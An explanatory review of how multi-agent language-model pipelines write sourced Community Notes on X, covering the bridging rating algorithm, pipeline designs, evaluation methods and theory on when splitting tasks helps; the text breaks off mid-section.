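# Multi-agent language-model pipelines for writing sourced explanatory notes: designs, accuracy and reliability

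## What a note-writing pipeline is and what counts as an accurate note

An explanatory note is a short text under a social media post that corrects the post or adds missing context, and links to sources. A note-writing pipeline uses a language model (a program that generates text in answer to a written request) to produce these notes in steps, such as searching, choosing evidence, writing and checking. The most prominent system for publishing such notes is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, which began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes, other volunteers rate them, and the public sees only notes that score well enough. Since July 2025, outside developers have also been able to submit notes from their own AI systems, which human raters judge in the same way (Laprevotte 2026, *Needs More Ratings*, a study of how X selects notes). Developers' software can use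 X's programming interface to fetch posts that are eligible for a note, get a draft evaluated and submit the result.

A note-writing pipeline takes a post that may mislead and writes a few sentences correcting it, with links, in at most 280 characters. Each link counts as one character, however long its address, according to *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a study of notes on health claims. Most of the work comes before the writing. The pipeline has to work out what the post claims, find out whether that is true, and pick a page or two that a doubtful reader would accept. Sometimes it should write no note because the post is a joke or an opinion. Choosing to write nothing is called abstention.

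### Calls, agents and pipelines

A model call is one prompt to a language model and the one answer it returns, including any web searches the model makes along the way. The simplest note writer makes a single call, giving the model the post and asking for a sourced note, and uses the answer unchanged. To find out whether a more elaborate system is worth the trouble, researchers compare it with this single-call baseline, using the same model for both. Both should also have the same access to the web, because otherwise the comparison mostly measures the value of searching.

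A pipeline links several model calls and ordinary program steps so that the output of one feeds the next. Li and Bakker (2026) describe one in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran it on X for three months and released its code and prompts. A program first gathers the post's text, its date and descriptions of any posts it quotes or answers. Grok-4-fast, a model that can search the web and X, then handles retrieval, which means finding and reading outside documents to use as evidence. Another model, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the post needs a note. It abstained on 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and on a further 6.9% because the evidence was insufficient. Otherwise, GPT-5-mini writes the note. Checkers, which are steps that judge a draft and can reject it, then test whether the links are valid, the text fits the length limit and the wording sounds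 opinionated.

A handoff is whatever one step passes to the next. The most important handoff here is Grok's research output, because the writing call works from that and the post. If the research output leaves out a date, the writing call won't have it either, unless the model happens to recall it from training. The orchestrator is the program or agent that decides which step runs next and what each step receives. A short script is enough when the order is fixed, as it is here, but some systems use a language model.

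An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools. It may act over several steps. The distinction between an agent and a plain model call is blurry. Many people would call Grok's research step an agent because it uses search tools to pursue a goal, but it can equally count as one call that includes searches.

### Four properties of a note

Studies of note writing report "accuracy", "correctness" or "quality", and these words can refer to at least four things: whether the note is true, whether its cited page supports it, whether that page exists and is credible, and whether readers find the note helpful. In *GitSearch*, a paper on another note-writing system, Singh, Jaidka and Kan (2026) asked human evaluators separate yes/no questions on whether the information is correct, whether the sources exist, whether they directly support the note and whether they are reliable.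 They then asked about completeness and helpfulness.

Wu and colleagues illustrate their system with a post claiming that food and drinks contain aborted fetal cells. In the early 1970s scientists established the HEK 293 cell line from the kidney of a fetus. The biotechnology company Senomyx later used the line in flavour research but put no fetal cells into food, as The Columbian's *Not Real News* explains. According to AAP's *Processed foods contain human fetal cells is pure junk*, the claim seems to come from a misreading of that research, which used lab-grown cells in place of human taste receptors. Firmenich, which bought Senomyx in 2018, told Lead Stories for its *Fact Check* (2023) that neither company's products had ever contained human cells.

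A good note fits this into a sentence or two. To paraphrase one from Wu and colleagues' system, food and drinks contain no fetal tissue, labs have screened flavour compounds with a cell line from a 1970s abortion, and those cells never reach the finished product. The four notes below are invented variants of it, each with one fault.

> Food contains no fetal cells. Flavour researchers have used a lab cell line, HEK 293, that came from a baby born alive. [link to a 2019 fact-check]

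The last detail of this note is false, but the cited source supports it. Lead Stories' *Fake News* (2019) traces the cells to a "live-baby birth", which conflicts with the accounts above. A checker that only compares the note with the cited page will pass it, and only someone who reads a second source will notice the error.

> No food contains fetal cells. HEK 293, a lab cell line from the 1970s, has helped to screen flavourings but is not an ingredient. [link to a US food regulator's page on people at risk of foodborne illness]

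In this case the text is true and the publisher is credible, but the page is about something else. A model could plausibly make this mistake, since the page was among the five search results in Wu and colleagues' example and the model ranked it fourth for usefulness. People make it too: Wu and colleagues found a human-written note, on a post about COVID-19 vaccines and heart disease, that cited a general page on heart-disease risk with no mention of the vaccines. Raters on X still found the note helpful. In a subtler case, another human writer cited a study that found 7.3% fewer cancer diagnoses after the pandemic began, and presented this as a fall in cancer itself.

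> No food contains fetal cells. HEK 293, a lab cell line from the 1970s, has helped to screen flavourings but is not an ingredient. [link to an anonymous blog that makes the same points and gives no evidence]

The wording hasn't changed and the page supports it, but a sceptical reader has no reason to trust the page. A link that a model made up would be worse, because a page that doesn't exist can't support anything, so the note would fail on two properties.

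> Do some reading before you post. Senomyx ran heterologous receptor assays in immortalised HEK 293 cultures, which are not ingredients. [link to the AAP fact-check]

A note can have accurate facts and a sound source and still put readers off. In *Birdwatch*, the paper in which Twitter staff set out the rating method, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) warned that people may disregard a note that is combative or hard to read. They also worried that large groups may like a weakly sourced note because it fits what they already believe.

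Some of these properties take much more work to check than others. A few lines of code can test whether a link opens. Checking support requires a careful reading of the cited page, and checking credibility requires a judgment about the publisher. Checking truth may require reading well beyond the sources the note cites. Checking helpfulness requires asking readers or predicting their answers.

### How X decides that a note is helpful

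Raters mark a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the algorithm counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. Each note has one of three statuses: Currently Rated Helpful (Rated Helpful for short), Currently Rated Not Helpful, or Needs More Ratings. X shows only Rated Helpful notes to the public. About 9% of notes reach that status, according to Laprevotte, and they appear on average 26 hours after the post.

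Under a simple majority vote, whichever political camp had more raters could publish what it liked. X uses a bridging algorithm instead, in which a note scores well when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues published, the algorithm predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives to note $n$ as a sum:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is raters' general tendency to answer "helpful" and $i_u$ is this rater's generosity. The terms $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The algorithm infers this scale from the ratings alone, and in practice the scale lines up closely with the political left and right. The note's score, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains.

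Suppose two raters are at opposite ends of the scale, with $f_u = 1$ for the first and $f_u = -1$ for the second, and $\mu + i_u$ is 0.5 for both. If the first gives a note 1 and the second gives it 0, then $f_n = 0.5$ and $i_n = 0$ fit both ratings exactly, so the note counts as partisan and scores zero. If both give it 1, viewpoint can't explain the agreement, and the fit needs $i_n = 0.5$.

To become Rated Helpful, a note needs a score of at least 0.40, a viewpoint term between −0.5 and 0.5, and enough ratings to meet some further minimums. Wojcik and colleagues put the cut-off for Not Helpful at −0.08, while *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at −0.05. Notes in between stay at Needs More Ratings. A note's status can change for two weeks after the note is created, then locks.

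The number of ratings matters too, separately from what the raters think. When the algorithm fits the model it adds a penalty for every term that differs from zero, and the penalty on $i_n$ is five times the penalty on the viewpoint terms. Wojcik and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they minded publishing a bad note more than missing a good one. Since the penalty is fixed while the evidence grows with each rating, a note with few ratings stays close to zero. Laprevotte works out the size of the effect for a note with $k$ ratings:

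$$i_n = \bar{r} \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of what is left of each rating after generosity and viewpoint. In effect every note starts life with about nine ratings of zero. A note with $\bar{r} = 0.5$ scores 0.26 after 10 ratings and 0.41 after 40, and crosses the bar at its 36th, although raters think exactly as well of it throughout.

Many notes get stuck this way. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every condition except the score and found that a third already had a high enough average and lacked only enough ratings. Among those at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no further ratings from established raters after their first day. X has since added other scoring models, including one from late 2025 that can publish notes with fewer ratings, so the formula now describes only the core of the system. The June 2026 data behind *Two Fault Lines* (2026)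 include about 213 million ratings, so there is no overall shortage, but they are spread very unevenly.

None of these mechanisms tests whether a note is true, and a note's status can change even when the facts do not. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note refuting an unsupported story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, which was Rated Helpful within about three hours. The author of the post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and after about a day it had lost that status.

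Alimohammadi and colleagues found a slower kind of pressure on raters. Since September 2022, contributors have gained or lost standing according to whether their ratings match a note's eventual status. After that change, the share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, which they interpret as people learning to vote with the expected winner. Newcomers might explain some of the drop, but raters who were already active before the change shifted more than those who joined afterwards. Still, the crowd's notes are often accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate.

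### Model judges and what each kind of study measures

Human evaluation is slow, so many researchers score notes with a model judge, which is a language model that receives the note, often along with the post and passages from the cited pages, and returns a verdict. Wu and colleagues judge each note on relevance, correctness and helpfulness, in that order, and a note that fails one test does not go on to the next. GPT-4.1 judges relevance, meaning whether any retrieved passage helps a reader assess the post, and correctness, meaning whether the note distorts any of its sources. For helpfulness, they trained a small medical model, HealthJudge, on the verdicts of X's raters. HealthJudge receives the post and the note's text without the links.

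"Correctness" in this scheme roughly means citation support. The judge compares the note with one passage of 512 tokens (a few hundred words) from each page and does not check whether the page itself is right. The note about a baby born alive would probably pass. HealthJudge predicts what the crowd would say, so it presumably has the crowd's weaknesses too.

In what Wu and colleagues call a sanity check, three graduate students reviewed 100 relevance verdicts and 100 correctness verdicts from such a judge. Their majority view matched all of the relevance verdicts and 97 of the correctness verdicts. But the students saw the judge's verdict and reasoning and only had to decide whether these were acceptable, which is a much easier test to pass than a comparison with blind human labels. HealthJudge was given a harder test on 1,000 unseen notes whose status the crowd had settled, and reached 81%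 accuracy averaged over the two classes, against 74% for GPT-4.1.

Li and Bakker analyse real ratings on X, along with the optional tags that raters can attach, such as "incorrect" or "good sources". They also grade links by looking up the publisher in Media Bias/Fact Check, a catalogue of news outlets. It covered 57.9% of the links in their system's notes and 38.4% of those in human notes. Wojcik and colleagues ran a survey experiment in which some people saw a post with its note and others saw the post alone, then compared how many in each group agreed with the post's claim. This measures whether a note changes minds, which is related to helpfulness but not the same.

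| Kind of study | Note is true | Cited page supports it | Page exists and is credible | Readers find it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on X (Li and Bakker) | Only through raters' tags | Only through raters' tags | Only through raters' tags | Yes |
| Catalogue of publishers (Li and Bakker) | No | No | Credibility, for listed publishers | No |
| Model judges (Wu and colleagues) | No | Roughly, as "correctness" | No | Predicted from past ratings |
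| Survey experiment (Wojcik and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes, and whether it changes minds |
| Human evaluation form (*GitSearch*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even the "yes" for truth in the last row needs some care. The form has separate questions on whether the note is factually correct and whether its sources support it, but an evaluator who reads only the linked pages will answer the second question both times.

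## How the work is divided among prompts and agents

When a note fails on one of the four properties, the cause is often several steps before the writing. A false statement may come from a bad source, and a link to an irrelevant page usually comes from the step that selected the evidence. Most note writers, whatever their design, do the same eight jobs: decide whether the post needs a note, analyse its claim, write search queries, gather evidence, select the best of it, draft the note, check the draft, and submit it or abstain.

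The table shows the post about fetal cells in food at each of these stages. The handoffs are invented, but the facts in them come from The Columbian, AAP and Lead Stories.

| Stage | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a note is needed | The post and the replies under it | "Yes": the post makes a factual claim, and people in the replies believe it |
| Analyse the claim | The post | Two questions: does food contain fetal cells, and where does the story come from? |
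| Write search queries | The two questions | "fetal cells in food fact-check" and "HEK 293 flavour research" |
| Gather evidence | The queries | The text of four pages: The Columbian, AAP, Lead Stories (2019) and a food regulator's page on foodborne illness |
| Select evidence | The four pages and the two questions | Passages from The Columbian and AAP, with their addresses. The regulator's page is off the subject, and the 2019 page conflicts with the others on where the cells came from |
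| Draft | The post and the two passages | "Senomyx used HEK 293, a lab cell line from the 1970s, in flavour research. It put no fetal cells into food. [link to The Columbian]" |
| Check | The draft and the full text of the linked page | "Pass": the link opens, the text fits the limit and the page supports both sentences |
| Submit or abstain | The draft and the verdict | The note, which goes to X, or nothing if the draft failed |

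Real systems merge and reorder these stages, and they differ most in when they decide whether a note is needed. Deciding early avoids researching jokes and opinions, but a model that decides after the research has some idea whether the claim is false. Li and Bakker's system decides after the research, and its prompt instructs the model to choose no note whenever it is unsure.

A wrong decision to abstain is hard to detect because raters can't judge a note that doesn't exist. Li and Bakker therefore checked whether people wrote notes on the posts their pipeline skipped. Of the posts it marked "no note needed", 39% received a human note and 7.8% received one that became Rated Helpful. For posts marked "not enough evidence", the figures were 45% and 12.2%. People wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts and 73% of the posts about AI-generated content in this second group, so the pipeline's tools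 probably missed evidence that was available.

### A fixed chain

The simplest way to join the stages is to run them in a fixed order, as Li and Bakker's writer does with three model calls.

```
research = search_and_summarise(post)        # call 1
verdict  = triage(post, research)            # call 2
if verdict is not "write": abstain
draft    = write(post, research)             # call 3
if the link opens, the text fits and the wording is neutral: submit
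```

The research call covers four of the eight stages, from analysing the claim to selecting evidence. It returns a sentence or two on who wrote the post and how commenters reacted to it, then a list of web addresses, each with a short description of how the page supports or undermines the post. The prompt asks for outlets across the political spectrum, and for an empty list if the search finds too little.

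Neither the writing call nor the final checks read the pages, so if a description overstates a page's findings, the note will probably overstate them too. Keeping research and writing separate lets a person read the list afterwards and see what evidence the writing call had. *GitSearch* also uses a three-call chain, in which a list of gaps in the available information guides the search.

An early chain on X handled checking differently. X admitted its first AI writer on 2 September 2025, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Nathan Young, who blogs as nathanpmyoung, described his writer and published its main prompt in full in *World's First AI Community Note*.

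A post reaches the writer once enough users have requested a note. Perplexity Sonar Pro, a model that searches the web, returns a summary with citations. Claude Sonnet 4 receives the post and the summary and drafts a note, or reports that none is needed. A program then opens the cited page and copies its text, and Claude Sonnet 4 checks whether that text supports the note. Finally, three filters, also run on Claude Sonnet 4, reject the note if the post was rhetorical or sarcastic, if the note describes something that did not happen, or if the correction is minor. The pipeline makes four model calls if one prompt covers all the filters and six if each has its own.

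The second filter exists because Young found that the model kept asserting that events had not happened, although it had seen only a small sample of the evidence. The drafting prompt therefore forbids remarks about missing evidence unless the linked source makes the same remark. In one of the prompt's examples, about rumours that Donald Trump had died, the bad note calls the rumours false, while the good one reports that he was seen golfing on 29 August 2025 and links to the report. The filter would probably also reject the draft in the table above, because its second sentence reports that something did not happen, even though The Columbian supports that sentence.

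The prompt also makes the model begin its answer with one of four fixed statuses, such as "CORRECTION WITHOUT TRUSTWORTHY CITATION". A program can act on this label without interpreting a paragraph of reasoning.

Young reported that people had seen the writer's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks. That figure depends heavily on how popular the posts were, and he gave no comparison with a single model call or with human writers. He called the writer "mediocre" and wrote that an earlier version had let through far too many bad notes. It is now mostly of historical interest, as one of the first designs that anyone could read and copy.

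### A loop in which one agent chooses the next step

A fixed chain follows an order of work set before any input is processed, whereas in a loop one agent chooses each action based on what has happened so far.

```
history = empty
repeat until the budget runs out:
    action = choose(post, history)           # one call per turn
    if action is "search" or "visit": add the result to history
    if action is "write": check and submit the note, then stop
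    if action is "abstain": stop
```

Letting an agent choose each search based on what it has already found suits claims where one answer leads to the next question. An agent working on the fetal-cells post might find the name HEK 293 on the first page it opens, and only then know to search for the company that used the cells. The number of calls varies from post to post. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoNote, a system for health notes that takes 12.4 turns on average. Its agent must search at least once and visit at least one page before it writes.

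Each turn passes the history to the next, and the history usually has to be shortened as it grows. An early mistake in the history can mislead the rest of the research. Suppose the agent first reads the 2019 Lead Stories article and records in the history that the cells came from a live birth. Every later prompt will contain that line, and later searches may start from it. Deciding when to stop is another weak point, because the agent that did the research also judges whether it is sufficient.

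### An orchestrator with parallel sub-agents

In one design, a lead agent splits the question into parts and gives each to a separate agent, which runs its own searches and reports back. Anthropic's research system, built for long and open-ended questions, works this way.

```
tasks    = plan(post)                        # 1 call
findings = for each task, in parallel: investigate(task)   # several calls each
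draft    = write(post, findings)             # 1 call
```

With three sub-agents running in parallel and making five calls each, the total is 17 calls, but the wait is only about as long as seven calls in a row. Two handoffs matter: the lead agent sends each sub-agent a task description, and each sub-agent sends back a summary of what it found.

The plan is the riskiest part. Suppose the lead agent splits the fetal-cells post into two tasks, one on whether HEK 293 came from a fetus and one on whether a flavour company used it. Both sub-agents correctly answer yes, but neither was asked whether any cells end up in food. A careless lead agent could then combine two true answers into support for a false post. Sub-agents that can't see each other's work may also miss a conflict, such as two pages that disagree about where the cells came from.

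A note has room for about two sentences and most posts make one main claim, so there may be little work to divide among sub-agents. The note-writing systems in Li and Bakker, Young, and Miller and colleagues don't use them. Sub-agents might help with a long post that makes several unrelated claims, or one whose text and video each need checking.

### Several drafts and a selector

Instead of dividing the task, a pipeline can attempt the whole of it several times and keep the best result.

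```
drafts = n separate attempts at write(post)  # n calls
best   = the draft with the highest score    # n more calls if a prompt does the scoring
if best passes the checks: submit
```

X's own Community Writer generates up to three drafts with each of two Grok models and keeps the best from each. The checking steps that Miller and colleagues list add up to as many as 34 calls for one pass over a post with an image. The scoring takes little compute because a small text classifier does it.

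The selector receives finished notes, usually without the research behind them, so it can compare drafts for clarity and tone much more easily than for accuracy. The classifier in the Community Writer predicts whether raters will think that a note addresses the post's claim and doesn't give an opinion. A selector of this kind could well choose a smooth note with a wrong date over a clumsy note with the right one. Selection also can't help when all the drafts contain the same mistake, which is likely when they come from one model and rely on the same misleading page at the top of the search results.

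### Draft, critique and revise

A pipeline can also work on one draft repeatedly, with one prompt finding faults and another fixing them.

```
draft = write(post, evidence)                # 1 call
repeat up to K times:
    comments = critique(draft, evidence)     # 1 call
    if there are no comments: stop
    draft = revise(draft, comments, evidence)   # 1 call
```

A writer-critic loop with K rounds makes at most 2K + 1 calls, so five rounds take up to 11. The writer sends the critic a draft, and the critic returns a list of comments. If the critic doesn't also get the evidence, it can only comment on the writing. Revision can add errors as well as remove them, for instance when the critic asks for more detail and the writer supplies one that no source contains. When the loop runs to its limit, the last revision goes out without review.

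People can also act as the critics. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts a note, and contributors' ratings and written suggestions guide its revisions. In debate systems, a closely related design, several models argue over a claim before reaching a verdict.

*Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (Sahnan, Corney and colleagues, 2025) presents QRAFT, which writes whole fact-checking articles rather than notes. A fact-checker supplies the claim, the verdict and the evidence documents, so QRAFT neither searches for evidence nor decides whether the claim is true. The team included staff from the fact-checking organisations Full Fact, Newtral and Pagella Politica, and began by interviewing four professionals about what a good article contains.

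QRAFT has three agents: the Planner, the Writer and the Editor. The Planner reduces each document to bullet points and proposes an outline, which the Writer turns into a draft. The Planner then compares the draft with a list of preferences from the interviews, and either approves it or changes the outline and has the Writer start again. This can go on for at most five rounds. The Editor then asks the Writer ten questions about unclear passages, each building on the answers so far, and turns the conversation into a list of edits for the Writer to apply. This review can also run up to five times. If every loop reaches its limit, the pseudocode makes about 125 model calls, plus one for each evidence document.

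Sahnan and colleagues tested it on 1,227 claims for which professional articles already existed. They measured how many of the individual statements in each generated article agreed with the professional one. QRAFT scored 83%, against 74% for one prompt to GPT-4o-mini and 72% for Storm, an older system that writes Wikipedia-style articles. (The paper gives the lead over the next-best method as 11 points. That is the lead over Storm; over the single prompt it is nine.)

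In QRAFT's articles, 1.29% of the cited addresses were not in the evidence set, compared with 2.30% for the single prompt. Without the Editor's review the figure was 3.51%, so planning and drafting alone did worse than the single prompt. When Sahnan and colleagues removed either the Planner's check of the draft or the list of preferences, the articles stopped giving web addresses and cited pages by title.

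The fact-checkers' own ratings were much less favorable. They read four articles on each of 12 claims about climate change and scored each article from 1 to 5, without knowing whether a system or a professional had written it.

| Article by | Presentation of evidence | Publishability |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 3.29 | 2.00 |
| Single prompt | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| QRAFT | 3.45 | 3.25 |
| Professional fact-checker | 4.79 | 4.83 |

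Most of the fact-checkers ranked QRAFT second, behind the professional. But it scored only 0.09 points higher than the single prompt on publishability, a difference over 12 claims that could easily be chance, and it scored lower on the presentation of evidence. A model judge had scored QRAFT higher on the presentation of evidence, by 4.56 to 4.11. The fact-checkers complained that QRAFT collected relevant facts without building an argument from them, and sometimes stated as generally true what held only in a particular context. They also said that a complete draft saved them little time, because they would have to verify all of it.

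These results date from March 2025, and current models would very likely do better with or without the extra roles. The disagreement between the model judge and the professionals is probably the more lasting finding.

### Merging drafts that people wrote

The last arrangement starts from existing notes. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) found that on 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, no note ever gained enough support for X to show it. They attributed this partly to useful facts being scattered across several notes. Under a post about Joe Biden's promise to cancel medical debt, one note cited the Supreme Court's ruling against his student loan plan, and another cited his administration's plan to remove medical debt from credit reports. The merged note, or Supernote, includes both facts.

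```
notes      = proposed notes still at Needs More Ratings
candidates = 100 attempts at merge(post, random selection of notes)   # 100 calls
candidates = those that are neutral, free of speculation,
             short enough and without new links     # up to 200 calls
best       = the candidate that the simulated jury scores highest
```

GPT-4o-mini writes the 100 candidates. Each prompt contains a different selection of the notes in a different order, with the ratings and tags they have received so far. Separate prompts test for neutral wording and speculation, which takes 200 calls if each test runs once per candidate. Ordinary code tests the length and the links.

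The jury is the unusual part, and it makes no language-model calls. It is a neural network that De and colleagues trained on 2.1 million ratings from X. Its inputs are numerical summaries of the post and the note, plus two numbers from X's own scoring algorithm for the rater's generosity and viewpoint. It outputs the probabilities that this rater would answer Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful.

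To score a candidate note, the program picks real raters at random and predicts how likely each is to give each possible answer. It then draws one answer per rater at random according to those probabilities and feeds the answers into X's bridging algorithm as if they were real ratings. Always taking the most likely answer would treat a rater with a 55% chance of choosing Helpful as certain to choose it, and De and colleagues found that this inflated the scores.

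They tested the jury on old posts that had several notes each. 70% of the time, it picked the note that real raters had scored highest, about twice the rate of guessing. When there were more than three notes to choose from, it was right 49% of the time.

The main experiment had 42 participants in the United States, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each saw 12 posts from a pool of 100, and each post came with its Supernote and its best existing note, in random order and without labels. Participants chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time. On X's scale from 0 to 1, they rated Supernotes 0.76 on average and the existing notes 0.58. In a smaller follow-up, 20 people compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates from the same pipeline and preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time. This comparison isolates the jury's contribution, which is positive but much smaller than the Supernotes'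 overall advantage over existing notes.

De and colleagues chose posts in a way that favored the Supernotes. They kept only posts where the jury had scored the Supernote above both the best existing note and X's threshold for Rated Helpful, and they left out posts where a human note had already succeeded. The 75.2% preference rate applies only to these selected posts, and the rate over all posts would presumably be lower. Participants could follow the links, but their task was to judge helpfulness, and nobody separately checked whether the notes were true.

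If one of the human notes contains a mistake, the merged version may repeat it in calmer language, and the rule against new links leaves the pipeline with no outside source to correct it. The model can also make mistakes when copying links. GPT-4o-mini gave an invalid link in 8% of its candidates, usually because it cut off part of the address, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 22%. Newer models probably make this kind of error less often, but the pipeline still can't produce a note for a post until people have written notes on it.

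### One model under several prompts

In many of these systems, one model does most of the jobs, and agent names such as "Planner" and "Editor" in practice refer to instructions in a prompt. In Young's writer, Claude Sonnet 4 drafts the note, checks it against the cited page and applies the filters. The note-writing roles in EvoNote all run on a single medical model, MedGemma-27B.

Often it doesn't matter if the same model both drafts and checks a note. The model can catch an unsupported sentence it wrote earlier when the checking prompt contains the full text of the cited page and the drafting prompt held only a summary. Splitting the work also makes the steps easier to inspect, whichever model runs them.

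Using a different model for the critic matters more when the evidence can't expose the error. Suppose a model learned in training the false story that HEK 293 came from a baby born alive, and the cited page repeats it. A critic that runs on the same model will probably miss the error. A different model might catch it, although models trained on much the same web pages may have learned the same story. A second model is also useful when it can do something the first cannot. Li and Bakker, for example, chose Grok for research partly because it can process video on X.

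When a team of agents does better than one model, the gain might come from the division into roles, a second model, extra information, or simply more computation. QRAFT's results don't show which, because QRAFT made dozens of model calls for each article while the single prompt made one.

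## When splitting a task should help or hurt, in theory

With a mathematical model, researchers can vary how work is divided while holding computing and information fixed, which QRAFT's experiment did not do. Several researchers have used such models to work out when splitting a task should help. Their results look contradictory, mostly because the researchers start from different assumptions.

### Errors along a chain

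Suppose a pipeline has five steps, each right 95% of the time, and the note is correct only if all five steps are. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of a correct note is $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. With ten steps it is about 0.60. For a five-step pipeline to produce a correct note 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time.

Real chains can do better than this, because not every mistake is fatal and later steps can catch some of them. Suppose a checker follows each step, catches 80% of errors, never rejects good work, and allows one new attempt that is as reliable as the first. An error then survives in 1.2% of steps, 1% because the checker misses it and 0.2% because the new attempt also fails. All five steps come out right about 94% of the time.

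A single call that writes a sourced note also has to work out the claim, find pages, choose among them and write, and it can go wrong at any of these jobs, so the 77% alone doesn't show that pipelines are worse. To compare the two designs, we need to know whether splitting changes the error rate of each job and how much information is lost between jobs.

### Why an ideal single agent can't lose

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) focuses on the information lost when work passes between agents. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that agents in a pipeline pass to each other. The agents compute $M$ from $C$, perhaps with some randomness, so anyone who already has $C$ learns nothing more about $Y$ from $M$.

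The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then applies. Processing data can preserve or destroy information about something else, but can't create it:

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose the last agent in the pipeline uses the best possible rule for turning $M$ into an answer. A single agent that has $C$ could write the same messages to itself, apply the same rule, and be wrong exactly as often, or it might find a better method. So the lowest error rate achievable from $C$ is never higher than the lowest achievable from $M$.

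In the fetal-cells case, $C$ might contain the full articles from The Columbian and AAP, while $M$ is a summary that mentions Senomyx's flavour research but not that the cells stayed out of the food. A writer with only the summary has to guess whether the food contained the cells. A writer with the articles could find the answer there, but might overlook it.

The argument assumes that no agent in the pipeline brings in new evidence and that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. The proof is about the best possible reader of $C$, and no actual model reads that well. The proof also sets no limit on reasoning. Tran and Kiela present their result as one about equal budgets of reasoning tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), but the inequality has no term for a budget.

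They relax the assumption of perfect reading by replacing $C$ with a damaged version of it. The full context still carries at least as much information as the messages, but the damaged version may not. A pipeline that filters and organises a confusing context can therefore beat a single agent that misreads it, although neither can beat the ideal reader. In their experiments, the single agent mostly matched or beat the pipelines at equal budgets, and did clearly worse only when they masked or scrambled most of the text.

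### New evidence, and evidence lost on the way

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a more general result that allows for outside evidence. They consider any network of agents that pass messages forward without loops, where some agents may receive signals of their own, such as the output of a tool. The network's expected loss is never lower than that of a single ideal decision-maker who sees all the same outside signals.

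A web search adds evidence that was not in the post. If a pipeline can search and the single call can't, the two have different evidence, so the condition fails and the pipeline may well do better. If both can search and they find the same pages, the result applies again and the pipeline has no advantage in principle. In practice, equal access to a search tool doesn't guarantee equal evidence, since a single call may stop after two searches where a pipeline would run six. Ao and colleagues therefore warn that a test in which the systems differ in tools or retrieved text can't show whether dividing the task helped.

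In their experiments, whether a tool helped depended on what the model already knew. GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7% of 200 general-knowledge exam questions correctly without help, and 87.2% when it could search Wikipedia. On questions about 200 fictional entities, a lookup tool raised its accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. Writing a note about yesterday's news is probably more like answering the questions about fictional entities.

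Ao and colleagues also quantify the loss at a handoff. If $H$ is the information available to the sending agent and $M$ is its message, the loss under logarithmic scoring is $I(Y;H \mid M)$, the information about the answer $Y$ that $H$ contains and $M$ leaves out. These losses add up along a chain, and none of them can be negative.

They tested this with a relay in which each agent saw only the previous agent's message. On the exam questions, accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, the last below the 25% expected from guessing. This setup is much harsher than real note-writing pipelines, because the later agents never saw the question and the first was told not to answer it. In Li and Bakker's chain, by contrast, the writing call still receives the post.

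The form of the message also made a large difference. On 50 of the questions, a three-agent relay scored 75.2% when it passed along a probability for each of the four options and 58.1% when it passed prose.

Agents can also lose essential information by passing on only probabilities. Suppose a post claims that a photo shows this week's flood. One agent finds out when the photo was taken, and another finds out when the flood happened. If each reports only how likely it thinks the post is true, both may honestly answer 50%, and the writer learns nothing. If they report the dates instead, the writer can settle the question by comparing them.

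In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) built test cases of this kind, in which one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the product's specifications. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications instead gave it in all 60. In a related task where theory predicts the exact loss, they measured a loss within 0.02 of the prediction in all nine settings with the larger of their two main models.

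Chu and Shen also varied who communicates first. One agent held a table of 16 or 64 entries, and another knew which entry mattered. With only 64 tokens for messages, sending as much of the table as would fit led to 74 correct answers out of 100, while asking for the right entry first led to 100. A compact code that fit the whole table within the limit did as well as asking. Li and Bakker's research call is like the agent with the table, because it summarises pages before any other step has worked out which date or figure the note will need. But receiving the full table isn't always enough. With 1,024 entries in the compact code, the reading model got 3 of 25 answers wrong until Chu and Shen gave it more room to reason.

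### The case that gains grow with the length of the task

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Tran and Kiela. They model a debate in which several agents attempt the same problem, read each other's answers and try again, before an aggregator gives the final answer. A task has a depth $d$, the number of sequential steps, and a width, the number of different skills each step needs. If one agent gets each step right with probability $s$, it completes the task with probability $s^d$.

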